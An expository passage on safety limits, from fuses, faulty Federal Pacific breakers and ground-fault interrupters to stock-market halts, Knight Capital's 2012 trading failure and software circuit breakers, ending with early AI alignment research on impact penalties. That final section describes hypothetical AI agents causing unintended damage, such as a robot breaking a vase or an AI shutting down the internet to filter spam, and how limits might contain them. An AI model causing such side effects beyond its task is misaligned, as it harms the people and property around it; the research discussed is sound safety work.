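Time-current curves also show whether nested breakers will trip in the right order. Suppose a house has a 100-ampere main breaker and a 15-ampere branch breaker, each with a magnet that acts at ten times its rating. An overload of 40 amperes on the branch trips only the branch breaker, since 40 amperes is well below the main breaker's rating. A short circuit of 500 amperes also trips only the branch breaker, because the main breaker's magnet doesn't act until the current reaches 1,000 amperes.

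At 1,200 amperes both magnets act, and the two breakers open at about the same speed. The main breaker may therefore open too and leave the whole house dark, even though the two have different ratings.

One remedy is to delay the main breaker by, for example, a tenth of a second, so that the branch breaker has time to clear the fault. But the delay also applies to faults in the main wiring, which no smaller breaker can clear. A 5,000-ampere fault there would then last 0.11 seconds instead of 0.01, with eleven times the let-through. Fuses are usually coordinated by making sure the smaller one finishes clearing the fault at a lower I²t than the larger one needs to start melting. Coordination therefore requires either tolerating a longer fault upstream or leaving a larger gap between the two devices' ratings.

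### Pennies and larger fuses

Protection also depends on having the right device in the circuit. According to *Practical Power System Protection*, when an open fuse kept blowing, people fitted larger ones until one did not blow, or sometimes used a hairpin instead. In *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2024), a report for homeowners and electricians, the engineer Jesse Aronstein describes how people put a penny in the socket behind a screw-in fuse so that the current bypassed the fuse. They did this because fuses blew too often or because they had no spare.

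The standard American screw socket made it especially tempting to replace a blown fuse with a larger one, because 15-, 20- and 30-ampere fuses all fitted it. If someone put a penny in the socket instead, the only remaining protection was whatever fuse was upstream.

Manufacturers responded with fuse bases that accept only the right size. In the German Diazed system, which dates from before the First World War, the tip of the fuse is wider for higher ratings, and an electrician fits the base with a ring too narrow for the tip of a higher-rated fuse. The American Type S fuse uses an adapter that screws into the old socket and is hard to remove. The adapter for a 15-ampere circuit will not take a 20- or 30-ampere fuse, and its shape makes it harder to bridge with a coin. The US wiring code now allows older screw-in fuses only as replacements in existing installations that show no sign of oversized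 fuses or tampering.

These bases made the limit harder to defeat but did not remove people's reasons for defeating it. Fuses with a longer delay prevented many of the false trips caused by motors, and breakers removed the need for a spare. Resetting a breaker takes a second and costs nothing, whereas fitting a larger one means opening the panel. But because resetting is so easy, a person can do it repeatedly without looking for the fault.

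### Breakers that fail to trip

A fuse works by melting, so it has few ways to fail. CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, notes that some may regard breakers as less reliable because they depend on several moving parts. The best-documented failures are in the Stab-Lok breakers made by Federal Pacific Electric, an American company whose products were installed in millions of homes.

In June 1980 the manufacturer's parent company, Reliance Electric, told CPSC that many of these breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. CPSC then commissioned tests of 122 two-pole breakers, the type that feeds a clothes dryer or other 240-volt appliance through two linked switches. Aronstein (1982), in *Calibration & Condition Tests Of Molded Case Circuit Breakers*, reported the results:

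| Test | Failed to trip when first tested | Failed to trip after 500 operations of the handle |
|---|---|---|
| 135% of rating, both poles | 31 of 122 (25%) | 39 of 107 (36%) |
| 135% of rating, one pole at a time | 125 of 244 (51%) | 144 of 220 (65%) |
| 200% of rating, both poles | 0 of 122 | 1 of 107 (1%) |
| 200% of rating, one pole at a time | 3 of 244 (1%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

Most of the breakers that failed to trip carried the excess current for four hours, well past the time limit. Some overheated so badly that their cases charred. Four of the 122 had the opposite defect and tripped at their rated current. The sample was not random, because Federal Pacific had supplied most of the breakers itself.

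Reliance did not deny that breakers failed the tests, but argued that they would trip reliably at most overloads unless somebody had operated them in a "repetitive, abusive manner". It also argued that when they failed, the current was too low to heat household wiring dangerously. This second argument is somewhat persuasive at 135 percent of the rating, where a wire gives off 1.8 times as much heat as at its rated current, but much less so at 200 percent, where it gives off four times as much.

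CPSC (1983) closed the investigation without deciding who was right. Its staff estimated that an adequate study would cost several million dollars, and the agency's whole budget that year was $34 million. Many readers took the announcement to mean that the breakers were safe, and in 2011 CPSC added a note that it had made no such finding. Reliance went to court to stop the agency from releasing some of its test data. In *Reliance Electric Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1991), the D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to the agency because it had not explained why it rejected the company's objections to the data's accuracy.

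Since then, Aronstein and a colleague have tested more than 2,400 used Stab-Lok breakers. About 40 percent of the 718 two-pole breakers failed at 135 percent of their rating, and 8 percent failed at 200 percent or jammed so that no current would trip them. Of the single-pole breakers, 13 percent failed at 135 percent, and 0.3 percent failed at 200 percent or jammed.

Owners who suspected a problem may have been more likely to send in their breakers. A New Jersey apartment building provides a better sample, because its management replaced the panels in all 63 apartments in the winter of 2008–9. Of the 378 two-pole breakers, 24 jammed, while none of the 452 single-pole breakers did. These breakers had been in ordinary domestic use, which counts strongly against the company's claim that only abuse causes jamming. After the replacement, residents complained that the new breakers were tripping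 for no reason. In several apartments, the cause was a real overload from added electric heaters that exceeded the circuit's capacity.

The number of fires the defect causes is much less certain. Aronstein estimates 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year by combining national fire statistics with the failure rates from the tests. Nobody has traced that many fires to particular breakers, and investigators seldom establish whether a breaker worked. Aronstein also ran the 1982 tests, so the later figures are not an independent check on the earlier ones. However, CPSC's own laboratory also found high failure rates.

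The breakers carried UL's label because Federal Pacific had cheated on the tests. UL's inspectors watched the company's staff test breakers at the factory but did not test them independently. Reliance admitted in a 1982 securities filing that Federal Pacific had obtained the label "through the use of deceptive and improper practices" (LegalReader, *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes*, 2018). A New Jersey court ruled in 2002 that the company had committed fraud. Electricians and building inspectors had relied on the label, much as their predecessors in 1897 had relied on the stamp on a fuse.

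The problem varies by brand. A paper quoted on an electricians' forum in *Failure rate of FPE and replacement UBI breakers* found almost no failures in the best brands and about 50 percent in the worst. A householder cannot tell a jammed breaker from a good one in normal use, because both carry current equally well and trips can be rare. Aronstein saw only two breakers trip in 43 years in one house.

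### The current at which people cannot let go

Even a circuit breaker that works perfectly does little to prevent electric shock. To protect people, engineers first had to find out how much current a person can withstand. Charles Dalziel, an electrical engineer at the University of California, studied this with volunteers from the 1940s on.

Each volunteer held a wire while the experimenters raised the current, until its effect on his muscles kept him from opening his hand. Dalziel called the highest current at which a person could still release the wire the let-go current. Turner's *Human Responses to Electricity*, a review for NASA, gives results for 114 men at 60 hertz, the frequency of the American supply. Their let-go currents averaged 15.55 milliamperes and ranged from 9.7 to 21.6. Household electricity alternates at close to the worst frequency for a person holding a wire. The average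 let-go current was much higher for direct current, at 74 milliamperes among 28 men, and for alternating current at 10,000 hertz, at 73 milliamperes.

Dalziel's group eventually tested 134 men and 28 women. Electronics World's *Mac's Service Shop* (1969), a magazine column that retold the work as a conversation between two repairmen, gives the averages as 16 milliamperes for men and 10.5 for women. The highest result came from a physiology student who had boasted of being as good as any engineering student.

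Dalziel looked for the current that 99.5 percent of people could release, because about half of people have a let-go current below the average. He arrived at 9 milliamperes for men and 6 for women. Only 28 of the volunteers were women, so estimating the limit for the most sensitive woman in 200 depended heavily on extrapolation. The volunteers were also mostly young and healthy, and there were no reliable results for children.

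Failing to let go is dangerous mainly because it prolongs the shock. Dalziel and Lee (1968), in *Reevaluation of Lethal Electric Currents*, note that 20 to 40 milliamperes across the chest may stop a person's breathing. Larger currents can cause ventricular fibrillation, in which the fibres of the heart muscle contract at random and the heart stops pumping. Experimenters could not test this on people, so they shocked dogs, pigs, sheep and calves and scaled the results by body weight. The current needed falls with the square root of the shock's duration. In the example that Electronics World gives, the danger for an adult begins at about 58 milliamperes for a four-second shock, which implies a threshold of

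116/√T milliamperes

for a shock of T seconds. By this formula, a person could survive 100 milliamperes for about 1.3 seconds and 240 milliamperes for about 0.23 seconds.

### Comparing the current out with the current back

The American ground-fault interrupter trips at about 5 milliamperes, one three-thousandth of the rating of a 15-ampere breaker. This is below Dalziel's limit for women. Safety engineers had used the 5-milliampere threshold before his experiments supported it.

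In a shock, unlike in normal use, some of the current returns through the person and the ground instead of the wire. A fuse sensitive enough to blow at 5 milliamperes would make the circuit useless, because at 120 volts that current supplies only 0.6 watts, too little for most night-lights. Likewise, a spending cap low enough to stop the agent on the shared drive from deleting files would also stop it from reading them.

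In a ground-fault interrupter, both wires of the circuit pass through a ring-shaped transformer. When the currents flowing out and back are equal, their magnetic effects cancel. If some current returns by another path, the difference produces a voltage in a third winding, and an electronic circuit opens the contacts. The device can detect a 5-milliampere difference whether the circuit is carrying half an ampere or fifteen.

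Engineers began using ground-fault protection on high-voltage lines in the 1920s, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Survey of Ground Fault Circuit Interrupter Usage* (1976). On a line with a 200-ampere breaker, this protection might trip at a ground fault of 20 to 40 amperes. German devices of the 1930s lowered the threshold to about half an ampere to protect industrial equipment, and French and Austrian devices reached 25 to 30 milliamperes around 1960. A 5-milliampere version that used transistors followed in the United States in 1962.

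The interrupter does not limit the size of the shock, only how long it lasts. The Bureau's survey takes 500 ohms as the lowest likely resistance of a human body, so the worst shock at 120 volts is about 240 milliamperes. UL's standard sets the longest permitted opening time, in seconds, at

T = (20/I)^1.43

where I is the fault current in milliamperes. This allows about 7 seconds at 5 milliamperes, 0.1 seconds at 100 and 0.03 at 240. At 240 milliamperes, the device must therefore open in about an eighth of the time that Dalziel and Lee's results suggest would endanger the heart. The person still feels the shock.

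Archer Gordon of Statham Instruments tested commercial interrupters by giving anaesthetised dogs 2,400 shocks. None of the 1,600 shocks between two limbs caused fibrillation, but 36 of the 800 across the chest did. The survey reports the view that the fibrillation does not matter much, because people rarely receive a shock across the chest and larger animals can withstand more current. That is reasonable, but the protection still depends on the path of the current. The device also does not open if somebody insulated from the ground touches both wires of a circuit at once, because the current through the body returns by the proper wire.

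False trips were the main objection to ground-fault interrupters. All wiring and appliances leak a little current to ground, and an interrupter cannot distinguish the sum of these leaks from a current through a person. UL placed 100 units around the United States for eighteen months. They tripped 46 times for apparently real ground faults, 26 times in connection with electrical storms and ten times for no known reason. If the storm trips count as false, each unit had a false trip about once every four years on average. That rate is low, but even a rare false trip is a problem on a circuit that supplies a freezer.

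Countries dealt with leakage differently. South Africa withdrew its 5-milliampere devices because of false trips and, after three years of study, settled on 20 milliamperes. France had good experience with 40,000 devices set at 30 milliamperes. Many people could not let go of a wire at that current, so protection depends on the device opening quickly. The United States kept the limit at 5 milliamperes and required appliances that leaked less. A 1969 standard limited leakage from portable ones to half a milliampere each, so ten of them together could still reach the limit. In boats, leakage was so hard to avoid that the 1975 wiring code dropped an earlier suggestion to use interrupters on shore power.

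The code recommended the devices near swimming pools in 1968, required them on new outdoor outlets at homes from 1973, and added bathrooms in 1975. It did not apply to existing buildings, although old wiring may well be more dangerous. Old wiring also leaks more current, so it would have caused more false trips. The National Bureau of Standards thought this exemption needed a better justification.

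Unlike an ordinary household breaker, an interrupter has a button that creates a small ground fault inside the device so that its owner can check that it trips. UL asked owners to press it every month. The survey described enforcement of this in homes as doubtful and listed the need for such frequent testing as a weakness.

### Arc faults

An electrical arc is a current that jumps a gap, such as where a nail has damaged a cable or a wire has broken inside a cord. According to ANSI's *Stopping Fires before They Start*, its temperature sometimes exceeds 10,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 5,500 degrees Celsius), easily hot enough to ignite wood or insulation. Yet an arc may not trip an ordinary breaker. If the arc is in a broken wire that feeds a lamp, the lamp still limits the current, and the gap reduces it a little further. A breaker with a threshold low enough to detect this arc would also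 cut off a healthy lamp, which draws slightly more current.

An arc between two wires can draw much more current, perhaps 100 amperes, but often in short bursts. These bursts may be too brief to heat the breaker's strip and too small to operate its magnet. A ground-fault interrupter also misses such an arc if all the current returns by the proper wire.

In 1994 and 1995 CPSC had UL study ways to prevent wiring fires. UL concluded that the most promising was to add arc-fault detection and ground-fault protection to conventional breakers. An arc-fault interrupter measures the shape of the current over time. An arc tends to go out each time the alternating current passes through zero and to strike again once the voltage has built up, which leaves flat stretches in the waveform. The arc also produces irregular high-frequency noise. A small electronic circuit checks for such features and opens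 the contacts if they persist.

Arc faults are difficult to detect because normal equipment can produce similar electrical patterns. The carbon brushes in a vacuum cleaner's motor spark continually, a dimmer cuts out part of every cycle, and a light switch makes a brief arc when it opens. Early arc-fault devices sometimes tripped on such loads. In one of UL's tests, a device has to open if it detects eight half-cycles of arcing within half a second, so it can ignore the spark from a switch. A motor that sparks for as long as it runs is harder to tell apart from a fault. A fuse maker can specify the melting current with one number, but the maker of an arc-fault device has to define a pattern that excludes the normal operation of every appliance people may reasonably plug in.

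The US code's 1999 edition required arc-fault protection for bedroom outlets in new homes from January 2002. The first devices mainly detected the larger arcs between wires. The code did not require protection against the smaller arcs in a single broken wire until later in the decade.

The evidence on fires prevented is weak. CPSC estimated that home wiring was associated with 41,500 fires a year between 1989 and 1998. ESFI, a foundation that promotes electrical safety, cites the agency's estimate that proper arc-fault protection could prevent half of all electrical fires. That estimate is a projection, not a comparison of fires in houses with and without the devices. A rule for bedrooms in new houses could have had only a small effect on the national total for many years.

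Whether the devices are worth their price depends a great deal on the age of the house. CPSC estimated that protecting ten more circuits would cost about $175 per home. In the same analysis, it estimated that wiring fires would cost society $243 to $267 per home over the life of the devices, or $363 to $387 if the devices went into houses more than 20 years old. On these figures, the devices would have to prevent at least about two-thirds of the losses to pay for themselves in the first case, but slightly less than half in the older houses. If they prevent half, they are worth fitting in old houses, which the 2002 requirement did not cover.

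## Automatic halts in financial markets and software, 1987 to 2020

Share traders know the level at which their market will halt and can sell before prices reach it, whereas a wire heats up the same way whatever the rating of its breaker.

American exchanges adopted automatic halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent in a day. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that exchanges should plan their halts in advance, since the alternative was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The account below of what followed comes mainly from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

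The 1988 rules stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. These were falls of 12 and 19 percent at the time. The index rose, so by January 1997 a 250-point fall was less than 4 percent. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, or about 5.4 and 8.5 percent.

On 27 October 1997 the Dow hit the first halt threshold, a 350-point fall, at 2:36 p.m., when it was down only 4.54 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second halt closed the market for the day. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found that the Dow had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign that the market had been running out of buyers, so the first halt was arguably a false trip.

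In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. These were too high to trigger a market-wide halt in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. In 2012 the exchanges approved the present thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent, which apply to the S&P 500, a broader index. The working group describes this choice as, in effect, splitting the difference. The exchanges had only a few sharp market falls to learn from, whereas Preece could melt as many wires as he liked to find their limit.

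### The four halts of March 2020

Under the present rules, a 7 percent fall from the previous day's close stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall does the same, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Each of the two lower thresholds can stop trading only once a day, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes of trading, from 3:25 p.m.

The 7 percent threshold tripped four times in ten days as the coronavirus spread:

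| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Each halt covered more than 9,000 shares and funds, but options exchanges still received about 5,000 trades after the halts began and later cancelled them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where traders buy and sell futures on the index, had no automatic link to the halt. Its staff waited to hear about it on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays, and the exchange did not cancel them.

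The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. In *Circuit breakers and market quality*, the World Federation of Exchanges also judged the halts on those four days favourably. Both groups represent exchanges that run such halts. Nobody can observe how prices would have moved without a halt, and trading might have calmed down anyway.

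Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were needed. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from Chen's business school, he says the data contain "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the threshold. On this view, prices were falling because the news was bad, and the market was working as it should.

### China's four days

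China's automatic trading halts took effect at the start of January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 percent threshold at about 1:12 p.m. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the market closed for the day at 1:33, about six minutes after trading had resumed. The regulator defended the system the next morning, arguing that the halt had given investors a cooling-off period and that the market needed time to adjust to a new rule (statement reprinted in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 2016).

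On Thursday the first halt came at about 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. Trading resumed 15 minutes later and lasted about two minutes before the index's fall reached 7 percent. Tang (2016), a Chinese newspaper reporter, relays the exchange's explanation that trades continued past each threshold because calculating the index, transmitting it and stopping the trading system all took time. Trades continued until 9:43:02 before the first halt and 9:59:09 before the second, by which times the index had fallen 5.38 and 7.21 percent. The overshoot was larger at the 5 percent threshold than at the 7 percent threshold, but both were small compared with the day's losses.

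The regulator suspended the halts that night. Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, who denied that the halts were the main reason for the slump but conceded that their "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one. Analysts told Reuters that the thresholds were too low and too close together. After a 5 percent fall, a trader who wanted to sell that day had to do so before the market fell two more percentage points.

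The Shanghai Composite, another index, rose 1.97 percent on Friday 8 January, the first day without the halts. This is weak evidence that the halts had caused the fall, because the regulator had also published new limits on sales by large shareholders on Thursday. A temporary restriction on such sales was due to expire on Friday, and rumours of huge sales had been circulating all week, so the new limits gave investors a second reason to feel relieved. However, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

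### Why sellers might hurry

Traders call the pull of an approaching threshold the magnet effect. In an early explanation, Subrahmanyam (1994) proposed that people who need to trade do so sooner if they fear the market will close. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effect can occur even if nobody panics and everyone understands the rule.

The 2017 draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang sets out the mechanism with two investors and one trading day. A share will make a single payment at the end of the day, and news changes the payment's expected size, D, with a volatility of 3 percent a day. One investor, the optimist, starts with 90 percent of the wealth. The other, the pessimist, has the rest and expects D to grow by 2 percentage points less over the day. The optimist values the share more highly, so he borrows from the pessimist to buy more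 of it.

Without a halt, the price S is a weighted average of the two views:

1/S = w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂

Here S₁ is the price if everyone were an optimist, S₂ is the price if everyone were a pessimist, and w₁ and w₂ are the two investors' shares of the total wealth. A quarter of the way through the day, S₁ is about equal to D, and S₂ is about

D × e^(−0.02 × 0.75) ≈ 0.985D

With 90 percent of the wealth on the optimist's side, the price is therefore about 0.998D.

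Now suppose a 5 percent fall closes the market for the rest of the day. An investor with borrowed money could not sell during the closure, and enough bad news would wipe him out. The model's investors avoid any risk of losing everything, so the optimist must pay off his loans by the time the market closes. He does this by selling shares to the pessimist, who will not pay more than 0.985D. At the threshold, the pessimist alone sets the price, even if he owns very little.

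Both investors foresee this, so the price starts to fall towards the pessimist's valuation before the halt. A quarter of the way through the day, the discount is at most 1.2 percent, but it builds up over a narrow range of prices. This raises volatility at the threshold to 6 percent a day, compared with a peak of about 3.2 percent without a halt. News that lowers the expected payment by 1 percent then lowers the price by about 2 percent. The effect is weaker later in the day because a closure would trap investors for less time.

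Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the increase in the probability of reaching the threshold that results from the halt's existence. A rough calculation gives an idea of its possible size. If the price moves as a random walk with daily volatility s, the chance that it falls by a further x within a fraction h of the day is

2Φ(−x/(s√h))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a price 1 percent above the threshold with half an hour to go, which is a thirteenth of an American trading day. The chance of a halt is about 23 percent if volatility is 3 percent, and about 42 percent if the approaching halt raises average volatility to 4.5 percent.

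A market behaves somewhat differently once it has halts, so a regulator who chooses a threshold using price records from before they existed will underestimate how often the halt will trip, especially if the threshold is tight. By contrast, Forbes and Preece could measure the heating of a bare wire and then choose a fuse, because the fuse did not change how the wire behaved.

One limit of the model is that its result depends a good deal on how many investors have to cut their borrowing before a closure. In one check, Chen and colleagues let news arrive in 500 small steps, so the payment could not fall below about half its starting value and the optimist could safely keep some loans during a closure. The magnet effect survived when he started with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but at 90 percent, the share used in the figures above, the halt had the opposite effects, raising prices and reducing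 volatility.

The model also assumes a market that works perfectly, so a halt can fix little. A real halt may give people time to correct a mistaken order or find out whether a rumour is true. Even in the model, halts have some benefit because they make daily price ranges above 6.5 percent rarer, though ranges between 4.5 and 6.5 percent become more common.

### Evidence from American prices

Chen and his co-authors tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports that they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and further sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster as the market neared the threshold, as the model predicts. Because volatility tends to rise after any large fall, this acceleration is better evidence for the model than the rise alone.

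The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07 percent but did not reach 7 percent. The index fell further after each of the four halts but never reached 13 percent. The group inferred that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds. One member had earlier served on a committee that wanted to raise the first threshold to 10 percent, partly because of China's experience, but now agreed that 7 percent was fine.

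But those days are a weak test. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after index futures had fallen to their own overnight limit. On 16 March trading lasted only one second before the halt, too short for a rush to sell. Only on 18 March did the market approach the threshold gradually, over about two hours. The model also describes a closure for the rest of the day, and in the United States only the 20 percent threshold triggers that at any hour. The market has never reached that threshold, and the working group drew no conclusion about it.

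China's second threshold closed the market for the day and was only two percentage points below the first, compared with six in the United States. This may explain much of the difference between the two countries. Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which is higher in China. Chen also advises looking for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices, since prices can fall because of bad news even when the market is working properly.

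### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide halt can also miss a fault in a single firm. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the causes back nine years. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

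Knight's router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept a running count of the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the count to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order had been filled.

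In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

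At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the exchanges without counting the shares traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

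When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer. The account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The programmers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

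Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Knight's positions also show why it matters which quantity a limit measures. Its purchases and sales largely cancelled out, so a limit on its net position would have registered only about $0.35 billion of the $6.65 billion. The S&P 500 would have been no better a warning, even though 37 of the stocks Knight traded moved by more than 10 percent while it accounted for over half of their trading.

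### Limits that were not connected

Knight had several limits, but none could stop the router. The account where the trades collected had a $2 million limit, which the positions would have passed in less than a second if they grew at a steady rate. But no program linked that limit to the sending of orders.

The main tool for monitoring risk, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to memorize them. It also fell behind during heavy trading, when accurate figures matter most.

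Knight had a control that kept order prices within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, such as the 212. Other checks for mistakes came before the router, when the orders were still correct. The fault arose in the router, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. Elsewhere in the firm, one trading group's strategies shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profits and losses, so Knight knew how to build such a stop.

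The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. It requires controls that act before an order enters the market and that are reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders that are mistaken in price or size, whether singly or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates

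A capital limit of this kind has to count unfilled orders as well as completed trades. Suppose a broker has a limit of $10 million, holds $7 million of shares and has $2 million of unfilled buy orders. The limit should block a new $2 million buy order, because the total could reach $11 million. Knight's position limits for its trading groups did not count unfilled orders.

Under the rule, each broker sets its own dollar limits, reviews its controls at least once a year, and has its chief executive certify that they comply. Separate limits are sensible for firms of very different sizes, but an inspector cannot check them against a table, as inspectors could under the 1897 wiring code. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen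 if the router failed.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices. It corrected that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. After the 2012 failure, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which had already given Knight a far stronger reason to want a working limit.

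### Circuit breakers in software

Programmers have their own circuit breaker, which the software engineer Michael Nygard popularised in 2007 in the first edition of *Release It!* (second edition, 2018). It addresses a different problem, which arises when a program depends on a service on another computer. If that service stops answering, the program's requests to it pile up. Fowler (2014) explains in *Circuit Breaker* that the waiting requests can use up the program's resources, so that it fails as well and causes other programs to fail too.

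The circuit breaker is a small piece of code around each request to the service. It has three states:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every request at once, without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** after a set time, the breaker lets a trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

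The names "open" and "closed" follow electrical usage, in which current flows through a closed switch. *Distributed Application Architecture Patterns* warns that they can mislead programmers, who may expect "open" to mean that requests can go through.

Infuse, a software library that follows Nygard's design, by default opens its breaker after five failures and waits 60 seconds before trying again. Suppose an online shop sends 20 requests a second to a payment service and gives up on any request that gets no reply within two seconds. The payment service then goes down for 150 seconds. The first request fails two seconds into the outage and the fifth at 2.2 seconds, by which time the shop has sent about 44 requests, which are the let-through. The breaker then opens and refuses about 1,200 requests over the next minute, so the shop can immediately tell customers to try again later.

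At about 62 seconds the breaker sends a trial request, which fails two seconds later. A second trial at about 124 seconds also fails. The third, at about 186 seconds, succeeds, so the shop has refused payments for about 36 seconds after the service recovered. A shorter wait would reduce this delay but would send more trial requests to a service that is having trouble restarting.

The time limit on each request matters as much as the count of failures. If the shop waited ten seconds before giving up on a request, about 200 requests would be pending when the first one failed. A shop that could handle only 100 at a time would have stopped working five seconds into the outage, before the breaker had counted any failures.

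Designers can also change what counts as a fault. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker opens only after a certain number of failures within a certain period, so occasional errors do not accumulate and trip it. Unlike a household breaker, it resets itself, but only after several trial requests in a row succeed. Automatic resetting is reasonable when somebody else is repairing the outage and a failed trial does almost no harm.

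This kind of breaker protects the caller from a failing service and reduces the number of requests that service receives, but it does not prevent harm done by the caller. Knight's router would not have tripped it, because the exchanges were working normally and filling the orders they received. An agent that deletes the wrong four hundred files would not trip it either, as long as the storage service carried out each deletion without an error.

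## Early theory on limiting an AI's effects, 2016 to 2022

Every trip limit described so far is based on one quantity, such as amperes, index points or failed requests, and misses harm that doesn't change that quantity. From about 2016, researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, looked for a quantity to represent the total effect of an AI's actions, which they called impact. If researchers could measure impact as reliably as electric current, a single limit would cover broken vases, deleted files and damage nobody had anticipated.

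Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agents in this section are such programs, not language models with tools, and they often act in simulated worlds of a few dozen squares.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns its reward by moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because only the box affects its reward. A designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible accident. The paper suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact.

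Change is hard to measure. A robot that loses points whenever the room differs from its original state will also try to stop people from changing the room. Designers can instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but suddenly standing still is dangerous for a robot carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room. For example, a spinning fan may count as staying the same or as always changing.

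Amodei and colleagues also considered empowerment, a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings. The measure is well defined but does not track harm. A button that cuts power to a million homes has only two settings, so it counts as one bit of empowerment. An agent has a great deal of empowerment if somebody merely writes down everything it does. Penalising empowerment could also lead an agent to break a vase now to remove its ability to break it later.

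### Comparing two worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had much more powerful systems in mind. They point out that an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet. They propose giving it the objective

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets the penalty's weight. The task score has an upper bound, so that no success, however great, can outweigh an unlimited penalty.

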